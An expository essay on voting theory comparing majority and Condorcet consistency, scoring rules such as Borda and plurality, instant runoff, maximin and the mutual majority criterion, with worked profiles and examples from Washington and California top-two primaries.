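# Majority and Condorcet consistency: what they guarantee about an election's winner, and what they leave open within a winning group

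## The two guarantees and when they apply

Majority consistency and Condorcet consistency are two standards for voting methods that pick one winner from several candidates. A majority-consistent method elects the candidate whom more than half the voters rank first, if there is one. A Condorcet-consistent method elects the candidate who would beat every rival in a two-way vote, if there is one. The second standard is named after the Marquis de Condorcet (1743–1794), a French mathematician and philosopher. Voting theorists call such standards axioms and can prove whether a given method satisfies them.

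With only two candidates, the two standards coincide, and the case for them is very strong. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, for an odd number of voters, simple majority voting is the only method with four properties: it always returns a single winner, it treats all voters alike, it treats both candidates alike, and a winner never loses by gaining a vote (Grossi 2021, *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*). Suppose another method with these properties elected y although x had more votes. If the two names are swapped on every ballot, x must win with the smaller number of votes, because the method treats the candidates alike. If voters then move from y to x until x has the larger number again, x still wins, because gaining votes never makes a winner lose. Since the method treats all voters alike, it doesn't matter which voters moved, so x must win whenever it has that larger number.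 This contradicts the supposition that x lost with the same number of votes.

When there are three or more candidates, "the candidate with the support of more than half the voters" has more than one meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* starts its discussion with this ambiguity. The phrase could mean a candidate ranked first on more than half of all the ballots, or a candidate whom more than half the voters prefer to each rival in one-on-one comparisons. Majority consistency is based on the first meaning and Condorcet consistency on the second.

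### Ballots, profiles and voting rules

We assume that every voter sincerely ranks all the candidates from best to worst, with no ties. A profile is the full list of these rankings in one election. A voting rule is a procedure that takes a profile and returns one or more winners. If it returns more than one, they are tied, and some further device, such as a coin toss or a chair's casting vote, has to break the tie.

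A profile also determines the result of every head-to-head contest. For any two candidates x and y, let h(x, y) be the number of voters who rank x above y. With n voters, h(x, y) + h(y, x) = n, and x wins the contest if h(x, y) is greater than n/2.

Four voting rules will come up again and again:

- Plurality elects the candidate with the most first places and ignores the rest of each ranking.
- The Borda rule gives points by position. With m candidates, a first place is worth m − 1 points, a second place m − 2, and so on down to 0 for last, and the highest total wins.
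- Instant runoff removes the candidate with the fewest first places, passes those votes to each voter's next remaining choice, and repeats until someone has more than half. If several candidates share the fewest first places, the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy removes them all at once.
- Maximin compares the candidates by their worst head-to-head results. It finds the smallest h(x, y) for each candidate x and elects the candidate for whom that number is largest.

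Plurality and Borda are both scoring rules, which give fixed points to each position in a ranking and elect the candidate with the highest total. Plurality gives 1 point for first place and 0 for every other place.

A candidate's Borda total also counts the head-to-head votes for that candidate. A voter who ranks x above three other candidates gives x three points and counts for x in exactly three head-to-head contests. Summing over all voters, we find that the Borda total of x equals the sum of h(x, y) over all rivals y. Borda worked this out for three candidates in *On elections by ballot* and noted that it holds for any number. Condorcet's approach and Borda's therefore use the same table of results, but Condorcet's uses only the winner of each contest, while Borda's adds up the votes.

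### Majority winners and Condorcet winners

A majority winner is a candidate whom more than half the voters rank first. There can be at most one, because each voter ranks only one candidate first.

A Condorcet winner is a candidate who wins every head-to-head contest. Again, there can be at most one. If x and y were both Condorcet winners, each would beat the other, so h(x, y) and h(y, x) would both exceed n/2, which is impossible because they add up to n.

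Every majority winner is a Condorcet winner. Suppose more than half the voters rank x first. Each of them ranks x above every rival y, so h(x, y) > n/2 for each y. The converse is false, as the next example shows.

Condorcet consistency implies majority consistency, because a majority winner is always the Condorcet winner, and a Condorcet consistent rule elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. The converse is false. Plurality is majority consistent, since a candidate with more than half the first places has more of them than anyone else, but it can fail to elect a Condorcet winner.

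*Complexities of Majority Voting* (Miller, 2015) also shows that the two kinds of winner differ in who supports them. A majority winner beats every rival with the backing of the same majority, the voters who put that candidate first, while a Condorcet winner may need a different majority for each contest, and there may be no voter who belongs to all of them. It is therefore a little misleading to call a Condorcet winner the choice of "the majority".

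### An election with 100 voters

Kondratev and Nesterov (2019), in *Measuring Majority Power and Veto Power of Voting Rules*, use the following profile, with four candidates.

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 29 | a, b, c, d |
| 28 | b, a, c, d |
| 22 | c, d, a, b |
| 21 | c, d, b, a |

Each cell of the next table gives the number of voters who rank the row candidate above the column candidate. The last column gives the row's sum, which is the row candidate's Borda total.

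| | a | b | c | d | Borda total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | – | 51 | 57 | 57 | 165 |
| **b** | 49 | – | 57 | 57 | 163 |
| **c** | 43 | 43 | – | 100 | 186 |
| **d** | 43 | 43 | 0 | – | 86 |

Candidate c gets 43 first places, a gets 29, b gets 28 and d gets none. Nobody has more than 50, so there is no majority winner. But a is the Condorcet winner, beating b by 51 to 49 and c and d by 57 to 43 each. The majorities behind these wins are different. The 29 voters in the first row and the 28 in the second prefer a to c and d, while the 29 in the first row and the 22 in the third prefer a to b.

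Plurality elects c, with 43 first places. Borda also elects c, by 186 points to 165 for a and 163 for b, even though c loses to both of them head-to-head. As the table shows, c gets 100 points from its contest with d because all 100 voters rank c above d, whereas a and b each get only 57 from theirs. Without d, whom nobody ranks first, the Borda totals would be 108 for a, 106 for b and 86 for c, so a would win.

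Instant runoff elects a. It removes d first and then b, whose 28 votes pass to a, and a defeats c by 57 to 43. Maximin also elects a, whose worst pairwise result is 51 votes, compared with 49 for b, 43 for c and 0 for d.

Majority consistency does not constrain the outcome in this profile, because its condition does not hold. A majority-consistent rule may elect c, as plurality does, or even d. Condorcet consistency does apply, and it requires the rule to elect a.

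That requirement can determine which member of a group wins. More than half the voters, 57 of them, rank both a and b above both c and d (a pattern known as a mutual majority). Suppose a and b belong to one party and c and d to another. The head-to-head results favour the first party and also settle which of its two members takes the seat, because a beats b and a Condorcet-consistent rule must therefore elect only a. The margin is thin and depends partly on the 43 voters who would rather have neither, but the axiom applies regardless of how large a win is or which voters produced it.

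Suppose one of the 22 voters with the ranking c, d, a, b switches the last two places. The contest between a and b is then tied at 50 to 50, so there is no Condorcet winner. The 57 voters who prefer a and b to the other two have not changed their rankings, and a and b still beat c and d by 57 to 43. Yet Condorcet consistency now permits any outcome, including the election of d, whom every voter ranks below c. If a second voter makes the same switch, the axiom applies again and requires b to win, because b now beats a by 51 to 49. Instant runoff, which agreed with the Condorcet winner in the original profile only by luck, would still elect a, because no first choices have changed and b is still eliminated before a.

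### When there is no Condorcet winner

Both axioms have the form "if there is a candidate of this kind, elect that candidate". They determine the winner when such a candidate exists and exclude nobody otherwise. A rule can therefore violate Condorcet consistency only in a profile that has a Condorcet winner.

An extreme case is what Grossi calls the Condorcet rule, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise declares a tie among all the candidates. It satisfies the axiom, but in the 50 to 50 profile above it would return a, b, c and d together. Most people would want to exclude at least d, and that requires a further principle.

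A level contest is one way for the condition to fail, and two voters who disagree about two candidates are enough to produce it. With an odd number of voters no contest can end level, and failure takes at least three voters and three candidates. The standard example is this one:

| Voter | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c |
| 2 | b, c, a |
| 3 | c, a, b |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer a to b, voters 1 and 2 prefer b to c, and voters 2 and 3 prefer c to a. So a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each by two votes to one. Each voter ranks the candidates in a consistent order, but the head-to-head results form a cycle. This is called the Condorcet paradox, or a majority cycle. Every candidate loses to another, so there is no Condorcet winner. There is no majority winner either, because each voter ranks a different candidate first.

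Plurality, Borda and maximin all return a three-way tie, because each candidate has one first place, three Borda points and a worst head-to-head result of one vote. The Smith set is the smallest group of candidates who each beat everyone outside it. In this cycle it contains all three candidates, so it doesn't narrow the choice.

A Condorcet winner can exist even when some of the candidates form a cycle. Miller gives a profile that amounts to the one above with a fourth candidate, v, whom all three voters rank second. Then v beats a with the votes of voters 2 and 3, beats b with voters 1 and 3, and beats c with voters 1 and 2. The cycle among a, b and c remains, but Condorcet consistency now requires electing v. Instant runoff would eliminate v in the first round because no voter ranks v top. People disagree about whether that counts against instant runoff or against the axiom.

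### Where the axioms come from

Condorcet set out the idea in his *Essai* of 1785, a 495-page book on the probability that a majority decision is correct. Only a small part of it deals with elections with several candidates. He objected to plurality because a vote for A doesn't show whether the voter prefers B or C. In his example, 23 of 60 voters put A first, 19 put B first and 18 put C first. He then completed their rankings in two different ways. The figures below follow Barnett's translation in *The French Connection*.

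| Ranking | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 23 |
| A, C, B | 23 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 2 |
| B, C, A | 19 | 17 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 16 | 8 |

In the first example, C has the fewest first places but is the Condorcet winner, beating A by 37 to 23 and B by 41 to 19. The second has a cycle, in which A beats B by 33 to 27, B beats C by 42 to 18, and C beats A by 35 to 25. The plurality count is the same in both, with 23 first places for A, 19 for B and 18 for C. First places alone may therefore not be enough to determine whether there is a Condorcet winner, or who it is, unless one candidate has more than half of them. Condorcet remarked that cycles, which he called "contradictory systems", cannot arise in that case. For three candidates, this amounts to saying that a majority winner is always the Condorcet winner.

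Jean-Charles de Borda, a fellow member of the Paris Academy of Sciences, had the same complaint about plurality. In his memoir, he described 21 electors who give A eight first places, B seven and C six, although 13 of them prefer both B and C to A. He compared B and C to two athletes who exhaust each other and then lose to a weaker third. To fix this problem, he proposed the points method now called the Borda count.

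There is little evidence for the dispute between Condorcet and Borda that later writers often describe. Brian (2008), in *Condorcet and Borda in 1784. Misfits and Documents*, went through the Academy's records. Condorcet announced his book on 14 July 1784, and a week later Borda read his memoir to the Academy, claiming to have presented the same ideas in 1770. No trace of that earlier presentation has turned up. Condorcet, who ran the Academy's publications as Permanent Secretary, put the memoir into the volume for 1781, which was then in press, so many books still give 1781 as its date. The two men belonged to opposed camps in science and politics, but Brian found no sign of a scientific exchange between them.

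In the *Essai*, Condorcet criticized the method of an unnamed "celebrated Geometer", plainly Borda, using an example with 81 voters. A beats B by 41 to 40 and C by 60 to 21, but the points method elects B. According to Barnett, no reply from Borda is known.

The disagreement of principle is real, whatever passed between the two men, and it remains unresolved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with another 21 voters: three rank the candidates A, B, C, D; five A, C, B, D; seven B, D, C, A; and six C, B, D, A. C is the Condorcet winner, beating A by 13 to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7. But B loses to C by only one vote, does as well as C against A, and beats D by 21 to 0, which gives B a Borda total of 44 against 38 for C. Someone who thinks the size of those wins matters will prefer B, but Condorcet consistency requires C because C won all three contests.

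## Rules that respect a majority, for one favourite or a shared group

The Borda rule can pass over a Condorcet winner, and it can also pass over a candidate whom more than half the voters rank first. Five voters are enough to show this:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | a, b, c |
| 2 | b, c, a |

Three of the five voters rank a first and b second, while the other two rank b first and a last. Candidate a therefore has a majority of first places but only 6 Borda points, against 7 for b.

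Every scoring rule except plurality has profiles like this one. Lepelley (1992) and Sanver (2002), in *Scoring rules cannot respect majority in choice and elimination simultaneously*, both showed this. One way to prove it is to find how many first places guarantee a candidate's win.

### How many first places guarantee a win

Take a scoring rule for three or more candidates that gives s1 points for first place, s2 for second, and so on down to sm for last. The points never rise from one place to the next, and s1 is greater than sm. Suppose a share q of the voters ranks x first. The worst that can happen to x is that everyone else ranks x last, which leaves x with an average of q·s1 + (1 − q)·sm points per voter. The most dangerous rival is a candidate y whom all of x's supporters rank second and all the other voters rank first. That candidate averages q·s2 + (1 − q)·s1. So x is certain to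 win if

q·s1 + (1 − q)·sm > q·s2 + (1 − q)·s1.

Collecting terms gives q(s1 − s2) > (1 − q)(s1 − sm), and hence

q > (s1 − sm) / ((s1 − sm) + (s1 − s2)).

If the share is smaller than this, x loses to y in the profile just described. Baharad and Nitzan (2002) found the same threshold in *Ameliorating Majority Decisiveness through Expression of Preference Intensity*.

Because s2 is at least sm, the gap s1 − s2 is no larger than s1 − sm, so the threshold is at least one half. It equals one half only if s2 = sm. All the places in between must then earn sm as well, so every place below first earns the same, lower score. This is plurality, whatever the actual scores. Under any other scoring rule the threshold is above one half, and in a large enough electorate x can have a share of first places between one half and the threshold, in which case x is a majority winner but loses.

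Besides plurality, a rule that counts first places and breaks ties by counting second places also elects every majority winner, but it needs two sets of points, so it is not a scoring rule in the ordinary sense.

For Borda, s1 − sm is m − 1 and s1 − s2 is 1, so the threshold is (m − 1)/m. A candidate needs more than two thirds of the first places to be sure of beating two rivals, more than three quarters for three, and more than 90% for nine. In the profile above, a had 60%. At exactly two thirds, with two voters for a, b, c and one for b, c, a, a and b tie on four points each. The inverse plurality rule is the extreme case. It gives one point for every place except last, so s1 = s2 and the threshold is 1, and even a candidate whom every voter ranks first may have to share the win.

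Some writers do not regard a high threshold as a defect. Baharad and Nitzan object that under simple majority rule the minority's preferences cannot affect the result. The usual remedy is to require a larger majority, but this favours one of the options, generally the status quo. A scoring rule favours no candidate in advance, and it still restrains the majority because it takes account of how far down the ballot the minority ranks the majority's favourite. However, positions on a ballot are a crude measure of how strongly people feel. In the five-voter profile, b wins only because two voters rank c between b and a. If c withdrew, Borda would elect a by 3 points to 2.

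Plurality has the opposite weakness, since it can elect a candidate whom a majority ranks last. In Borda's example with 21 electors, it elects A, whom 13 of them rank last. Plurality is the only scoring rule that always elects a candidate whom a majority ranks first, so no scoring rule can guarantee this and also never elect a candidate whom a majority ranks last. Sanver showed that the same is true for a wider class of points-based rules.

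Many rules other than scoring rules satisfy majority consistency. Instant runoff elects a candidate as soon as they have more than half the first places. In plurality with runoff, the two candidates with the most first places go into a second round, which is decided by majority. A majority winner comes top in the first round and keeps the same supporters in the second, so they win. France and Russia elect their presidents by versions of this rule. Every Condorcet-consistent rule also satisfies majority consistency, including maximin and Black's rule. Black's rule, named after the economist Duncan Black, elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise.

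### From one favourite to a group

A majority may agree on a party without agreeing on a person, and majority consistency then gives it no protection. The mutual majority criterion is meant to cover this case. If more than half the voters rank every member of some group of candidates above everyone outside it, in any order within the group, the criterion requires the winner to come from that group. When the group has only one member, this is the same as majority consistency.

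Instant runoff meets the criterion, as Kondratev and Nesterov explain in *Weak Mutual Majority Criterion for Voting Rules*. The majority's voters rank every member of the group above every outsider, so each of their ballots counts for a member as long as any member is still in the race. When the rule removes a member, the majority's votes for that member pass to another one. If only one member is left, that member holds the votes of the whole majority, which is more than half, and wins.

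This argument holds only if the rule removes candidates one at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia's version, which removes everyone who shares the fewest first places, can fail. Suppose 26 voters put b first and c second, 26 put c first and b second, and 48 put a first. A majority of 52 voters rank both b and c above a, but b and c tie for the fewest first places, so the rule removes both and a wins.

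Head-to-head results also favour the majority's group. If b is a member and a is an outsider, every voter in the majority ranks b above a, so h(b, a) is greater than n/2 and b beats a. Any Condorcet winner must therefore be a member. This means a Condorcet-consistent rule can violate the mutual majority criterion only when there is no Condorcet winner. Many such rules, including ranked pairs and the Schulze rule, never violate it.

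Maximin does violate it, as this profile with 15 voters shows:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | b, c, d, a |
| 3 | c, d, b, a |
| 3 | d, b, c, a |
| 2 | a, b, c, d |
| 2 | a, c, d, b |
| 2 | a, d, b, c |

Nine of the 15 voters rank a last, so b, c and d each beat a by 9 to 6. But b beats c, c beats d and d beats b, each by 10 to 5. The worst result for each member of this group is therefore 5 votes, while the worst result for a is 6, so maximin elects a even though a loses every contest.

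No scoring rule satisfies the criterion for groups of every size. For a fixed size k, the rule that gives one point for each of the top k places and nothing below does satisfy it, because each member of the group gets a point from everyone in the majority, while outsiders can get points only from the other voters. But when k is 2 or more, this rule gives first and second place the same points, so it doesn't protect a single favourite.

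This point count works much better when there are k seats to fill. In *Multiwinner Analogues of Plurality Rule*, Faliszewski, Slinko and colleagues (2018) study the requirement that if more than half the voters have the same k candidates in their top k places, those k form the committee. Electing the k candidates who appear in the most voters' top k places meets this requirement, but electing the k with the most first places doesn't. The committee has room for the whole group, so nobody has to choose among its members.

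Ballots that allow ties need a different definition, since a voter may put several candidates in joint first place. *Generalizing Instant Runoff Voting to Allow Indifferences* (2024) proposes one. If more than half the voters place the same candidate at the top, alone or jointly, the winner must be someone whom at least one of those voters places at the top. A version of instant runoff that counts each ballot for all its joint favourites satisfies this axiom. No rule based only on head-to-head margins can satisfy it. Ranked pairs and Schulze therefore fail it, although both meet the mutual majority criterion on ballots without ties.

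The mutual majority criterion can also conflict with scoring rules. In the 100-voter election of the previous section, 57 voters rank a and b above c and d, so the criterion requires a or b to win. Yet c gets more points than either of them under Borda, and under every other scoring rule in which each step up the ballot is worth at least as much as the step below it. Kondratev and Nesterov prove that a rule cannot respect this kind of agreement among scoring rules and also respect every mutual majority of just over half. The lowest majority share at which the two are compatible is 2k/(3k + 1) for a group of k candidates. This is one half for a single favourite and 4/7, or about 57.1%, for a pair, and it approaches two thirds as the group grows.

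### How large a majority each rule needs

Rules that fail the criterion can behave very differently from one another, so Kondratev and Nesterov measure how far each one falls short. For a group of k candidates, they find the smallest share q such that the rule always elects one of the group when more than q of the voters rank all k above every other candidate. A lower q means the rule gives majorities more power. In their results below, m is the total number of candidates and k is less than m.

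| Rule | Threshold | Conditions | Three candidates out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 1/2 | any k | 50% |
| Plurality with runoff | k/(k + 2) | 1 < k < m − 1; otherwise 1/2 | 60% |
| Maximin | (k − 1)/k | k > 1; 1/2 if k = 1 | 66.7% |
| Plurality | k/(k + 1) | any k | 75% |
| Black | (2m − k − 1)/(2m) | k > 1; 1/2 if k = 1 | 60% |
| Borda | (2m − k − 1)/(2m) | any k | 60% |

Most of the proofs compare an average within the group with the best an outsider can do. Under plurality, if more than k/(k + 1) of the voters support the group, their first places are spread over k candidates, so at least one member has more than 1/(k + 1) of all first places. The outsiders together have less than that. If the support is exactly k/(k + 1), the members may split it evenly and tie with a single outsider who gets the rest.

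Plurality with runoff has a lower threshold because the group only needs to get one member into the second round, where the majority will elect that member over any outsider. If the group has more than k/(k + 2) of the first places, some member has more than 1/(k + 2). The outsiders share less than 2/(k + 2), so at most one of them can have 1/(k + 2) or more, and the group gets at least one of the two places in the second round. If there is only one outsider, a bare majority is enough, because one outsider cannot fill both places.

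Maximin elects a member of a group of k candidates if the majority supporting the group is larger than (k − 1)/k of all voters. Every voter, including those who prefer outsiders, has a favourite within the group. Some member b must be that favourite for at least 1/k of all voters, and therefore gets at least that many votes against every other member. With a majority this large, b also gets more than 1/k against each outsider, and each outsider gets less than 1/k against every member. So b's worst result is better than any outsider's. In the 15-voter profile, the majority supporting the three candidates was 60%, but maximin needs more than two thirds.

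Under Borda, an outsider scores highest by coming first on every ballot outside the majority and just below the group on the majority's ballots, which gives (1 − q)(m − 1) + q(m − k − 1) points per voter. The group's members do worst when they share their points evenly and all other voters rank them at the bottom. Each member then gets q(m − (k + 1)/2) + (1 − q)(k − 1)/2. Setting the two expressions equal gives the threshold q = (2m − k − 1)/(2m). For k = 1, this is the (m − 1)/m derived earlier. If k stays fixed as the number of outsiders grows, the threshold approaches 1.

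Black's rule has the same threshold as Borda for groups of two or more, because Borda's worst case can be arranged so that there is no Condorcet winner, and Black's rule then uses Borda. For a group of two, this requires an exact tie between the members. Both beat every outsider, so if one beats the other, it is the Condorcet winner. With an odd number of voters the two cannot tie, so Black's rule protects a pair as well as instant runoff does.

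Kondratev and Nesterov also found Condorcet-consistent rules that come close to meeting the criterion. One elects the candidate who would need the fewest reversed votes in head-to-head contests to become the Condorcet winner, and its threshold is never above 5/8. Charles Dodgson proposed a similar rule that counts swaps of neighbouring candidates on the ballots. For Dodgson's rule, they could show only that k/(k + 1) is always enough, and they left the exact threshold open.

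All these figures are for the worst case. A majority below the threshold may still elect one of its candidates, and often will if most of its voters rank the same candidate first.

### How many candidates a party can afford to run

Suppose more than half the voters will rank all of a party's candidates above all others. The party can run several candidates, or hold a primary and run only one. Kondratev and Nesterov point out that the party can use the thresholds to decide when it can safely skip the primary. It can nominate any number of candidates under instant runoff, and two under plurality with runoff. Under plurality, it should nominate only one unless it has the support of at least two thirds of the voters.

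The same formulas also show how many candidates a party can safely run. A party with a share p of the voters is safe if it runs fewer than p/(1 − p) candidates under plurality, 2p/(1 − p) under plurality with runoff, or 1/(1 − p) under maximin. With 57% of the voters, it can safely run one candidate under plurality and up to two under either of the other rules. With 70%, it can run up to two under plurality, four under plurality with runoff and three under maximin.

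Borda gives a party the opposite incentive. Borda's threshold equals 1/2 + (r − 1)/(2m), where r is the number of rivals outside the party. If r stays the same and the party adds candidates, m grows and the threshold falls. Against two rivals, a party needs more than 66.7% of the voters to be safe if it runs one candidate, 62.5% if it runs two, and 60% if it runs three.

Washington State and California use a form of plurality with runoff. All candidates compete in one primary, and the top two go on to the general election, even if they belong to the same party. In Washington's 2016 primary for state treasurer, three Democrats ran against two Republicans. According to the Washington Secretary of State's *August 2, 2016 Primary Results* (2016), the Democrats had 20.36%, 17.97% and 13.24% of the vote, or 51.57% in total. The Republicans had 25.09% and 23.33% and took both places, so no Democrat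 could win in November. A party with three candidates is guaranteed a place in the general election only if they receive more than 60% of the vote between them.

The ballots recorded only one choice, so they don't show whether the Democrats' voters would all have ranked the three Democrats above both Republicans. But a split vote is the natural explanation. Beban's *Washington Top Two Highlights* also gives this explanation, and proposes sending four candidates to the general election and choosing the winner by instant runoff. The averaging argument supports this proposal. With four places available, a party running k candidates is sure of at least one place if it has more than k/(k + 4) of the vote, so a majority is enough if it runs no more than four candidates. Instant runoff then guarantees that one of the party's remaining candidates wins, provided a majority ranks them all above the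 other finalists.

Something similar almost happened in the 2024 primary for Washington's commissioner of public lands. Five Democrats shared about 57% of the vote and two Republicans about 42% (Buhain 2024), and no candidate had more than 22%. The Democrats' share was below the threshold for five candidates, which is 5/7, or about 71%. A Republican came first. The Democrat Dave Upthegrove beat the other Republican for second place by 49 votes, according to the Washington Secretary of State's *Office of the Secretary of State certifies recount*.

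California's 2026 primary for governor had 61 candidates, 24 of them Democrats and 12 Republicans. The Washington Examiner's *Becerra advances in California gubernatorial primary* describes weeks of fear among Democrats that two Republicans would advance, although Democrats made up nearly 45% of registered voters and Republicans just over 25%. One candidate from each party advanced instead, as Ballotpedia's *Xavier Becerra (D) and Steve Hilton (R) advance from the top-two primary* (2026) records. The formal threshold for 24 candidates is 24/26, or about 92%, but that assumes they split the party's vote equally, and only five Democrats were prominent in the polls.

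### Who chooses within the group

A party that is sure of winning still has to care which of its candidates wins. Kondratev and Nesterov describe a fictional five-candidate election in which different voting rules give very different results.

| Share of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 22% | Hillary, John, Bernie, Ted, Donald |
| 21% | Donald, John, Ted, Bernie, Hillary |
| 18% | John, Ted, Bernie, Donald, Hillary |
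| 19% | Ted, Bernie, John, Donald, Hillary |
| 20% | Bernie, John, Ted, Hillary, Donald |

The voters in the last three rows, 57% of the total, all prefer Bernie, John and Ted to the other two. Plurality still elects Hillary, with 22% of the first places. Plurality with runoff sends Hillary and Donald to the second round, and Donald wins it by 58 to 42. Under both rules, only a larger majority would have guaranteed that one of the three won.

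Instant runoff elects Ted. It first removes John, who has only 18% of the first places, and his votes pass to Ted. Bernie is then last with 20%, so he is removed next. The next choice on his ballots is John, who is already out, so these votes also pass to Ted, bringing his total to 57%.

Ted's victory satisfies the mutual majority criterion, but John beats every other candidate head to head: Ted by 81 to 19, Bernie by 61 to 39, Donald by 79 to 21 and Hillary by 78 to 22. John is therefore the Condorcet winner, and any Condorcet-consistent rule elects him. Borda also elects him, with 299 points to Bernie's 238 and Ted's 234 (per 100 voters), although 57% is below Borda's threshold of 60% for three candidates out of five.

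To see where John's victory comes from, we can separate the majority's votes from the others:

| Contest | The 57% majority | The other 43% | All voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| John against Ted | 38–19 | 43–0 | 81–19 |
| Ted against Bernie | 37–20 | 21–22 | 58–42 |
| Bernie against John | 39–18 | 0–43 | 39–61 |

Within the majority alone, there is a cycle in which John beats Ted, Ted beats Bernie, and Bernie beats John. The remaining voters favour Hillary or Donald, but they all prefer John to Bernie and Ted. This is enough to reverse the result between Bernie and John, so voters who wanted none of the three have in effect decided which one wins.

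The group's advantage over outsiders doesn't carry over to contests within the group. The majority alone decides any contest between a member and an outsider, but it can split over two members, and then everyone else's votes count too. In a group of two, the majority can be sure of electing the member most of its voters prefer only if more than half of all voters rank that candidate first. Otherwise, the remaining voters can reverse the majority's choice if enough of them prefer the other member.

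Under instant runoff the 43% have no such influence here. Their ballots count for Hillary and Donald until Ted has won, so their preference for John is never counted. Whether that is a fault depends on who ought to choose among the majority's three candidates. If the three are a party's nominees, its supporters may feel that their opponents should have no say in choosing among them. But the winner will represent everyone, and 81% of voters prefer John to Ted, including two thirds of the majority.

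The thresholds can't settle this disagreement, because instant runoff, ranked pairs and the Schulze rule all have a threshold of one half, even though the last two would elect John. Kondratev and Nesterov recommend instant runoff to societies that want majorities to be powerful, and Black's rule to those that want to protect minorities. They acknowledge that everything they prove about instant runoff holds for any rule that meets the mutual majority criterion, so their results give no reason to prefer instant runoff to the other rules that meet it.

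They suggest that if a majority is large enough to be certain of electing one of its own, other voters may stay at home, since they can at most affect which one wins. That would increase the majority's share and leave the rest with even less influence. They don't test this conjecture, because their model takes the voters as fixed. In the five-candidate election, though, the 43% would have a good reason to vote under a Condorcet-consistent rule, because John would no longer be the Condorcet winner if they all stayed at home.

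## Rules that always elect a Condorcet winner

Plurality is the only scoring rule that always elects a majority winner, and it can fail to elect a Condorcet winner, so no scoring rule is Condorcet-consistent. This argument uses different elections for different rules, but Condorcet found a single election in which almost all scoring rules fail to elect the Condorcet winner.

### One election against every scoring rule

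This is the 81-voter example that Condorcet used against the "celebrated Geometer":

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 30 | A, B, C |
| 1 | A, C, B |
| 29 | B, A, C |
| 10 | B, C, A |
| 10 | C, A, B |
| 1 | C, B, A |

A is the Condorcet winner, beating B by a single vote. A scoring rule, however, depends only on how often each candidate appears in each place:

| | First | Second | Last |
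|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 31 | 39 | 11 |
| **B** | 39 | 31 | 11 |
| **C** | 11 | 11 | 59 |

With s1 points for first place, s2 for second and s3 for last, A gets 31·s1 + 39·s2 + 11·s3 and B gets 39·s1 + 31·s2 + 11·s3. B therefore leads A by 8(s1 − s2). A can outscore B only if second place earns more points than first.

That leaves the case s1 = s2, the inverse plurality rule, under which A and B tie. A tie already violates the axiom, since the Condorcet winner has to win alone, but a coin toss could still give A the seat. A smaller profile rules out even a tie. Let four voters rank a > b > c, three b > c > a, two b > a > c, and two c > a > b. Candidate a beats both rivals by 6 to 5. It has four first places, four second and three last, while b has five, four and two. So b leads a by s1 − s3, which is positive under every scoring rule, and b also outscores c. Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024),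 in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, credit this profile to Christian Stricker and report that no smaller one does this. The economist Hervé Moulin had earlier suggested that 17 voters were needed.

Five voters are enough for a slightly weaker result. If two voters rank a, b, c and the other three rank b, a, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b, candidate a beats each rival by 3 to 2. But a and b each have two first places, two second places and one last place, so they get the same score whatever the points are, even if second place earns more than first. Breaking ties with a second set of points doesn't help, because a and b tie again. Adding candidates at the bottom of every ballot doesn't change the argument, so this example proves the impossibility for three or more candidates.

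With more candidates, the failure can be much worse. *Paradoxes of voting* (Fishburn 1974) considers scoring rules that give strictly more points for each higher place. It proves that for any number m of candidates, there is a profile in which at least m − 2 of them outscore the Condorcet winner under every such rule, so the Condorcet winner can finish ninth out of ten.

The mathematician Donald Saari argues that the scoring rules are right to elect B in Condorcet's example, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls his work the most persuasive case against always electing the Condorcet winner. Of the 81 voters, he groups 30 into a cycle, with ten each ranking the candidates ABC, BCA and CAB. Three more form the reverse cycle. The remaining 48 all rank C last and prefer B to A by 28 to 20. Within each cycle, every candidate appears equally often in every place, so Saari treats those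 voters as cancelling out and decides the election by the other 48.

Scoring rules cancel cycles in this way, but head-to-head counts don't. The thirty voters in the first cycle prefer A to B by 20 to 10, and A's one-vote win depends on them. The disagreement is therefore about whether these voters have expressed a preference between A and B. As a group, they are evenly balanced among the three candidates. But if C had not stood, they would have favoured A by two to one, and it's hard to see why anyone would then want to cancel their votes.

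### What Borda does guarantee

Borda fails the axiom, but it never puts a Condorcet winner last. To see why, define the margin of x over y as h(x, y) − h(y, x), the number of votes by which x beats y. It is negative if x loses. Since the two counts add up to n, the margin equals 2h(x, y) − n. If we add up the margins of x over all m − 1 rivals, we get

sum of margins = 2 × (Borda total of x) − n(m − 1).

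Each voter gives out m(m − 1)/2 points, so the average Borda total is n(m − 1)/2. A candidate's margins therefore sum to twice the difference between that candidate's Borda total and the average.

A Condorcet winner has only positive margins, so their Borda total is above average. A Condorcet loser, a candidate who loses every head-to-head contest, has only negative margins and a total below average. So Borda never elects a Condorcet loser and never ranks a Condorcet winner last. Together with Fishburn's theorem, this shows that the lowest a Condorcet winner can place under Borda is second to last. In the 81-voter election, the average is 81 points. A has 101, B has 109, and C, who loses both contests, has 33.

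No other scoring rule offers either guarantee. Plurality, for instance, elects a Condorcet loser in Borda's example with 21 electors. Doi and Nakamura (2026), in *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules*, asked whether a rule that is close to Borda is at least safer than one that is far from it. With three candidates, we can set first place at 1 point and last place at 0, and describe each rule by its score s for second place. Borda has s = 1/2. Doi and Nakamura quote earlier calculations for 101 voters of how often each rule elects a Condorcet loser when there is one:

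| Score for second place | Probability of electing the Condorcet loser |
|---|---|
| 0 (plurality) | 4.7% |
| 0.2 | 1.3% |
| 0.4 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 (Borda) | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 1.4% |
| 1 (inverse plurality) | 4.5% |

On average, then, rules closer to Borda elect a Condorcet loser less often, but this doesn't make them safer in every election. Doi and Nakamura prove that for any scoring rule other than Borda, and any second scoring rule, there is a profile in which the first elects a Condorcet loser and the second does not.

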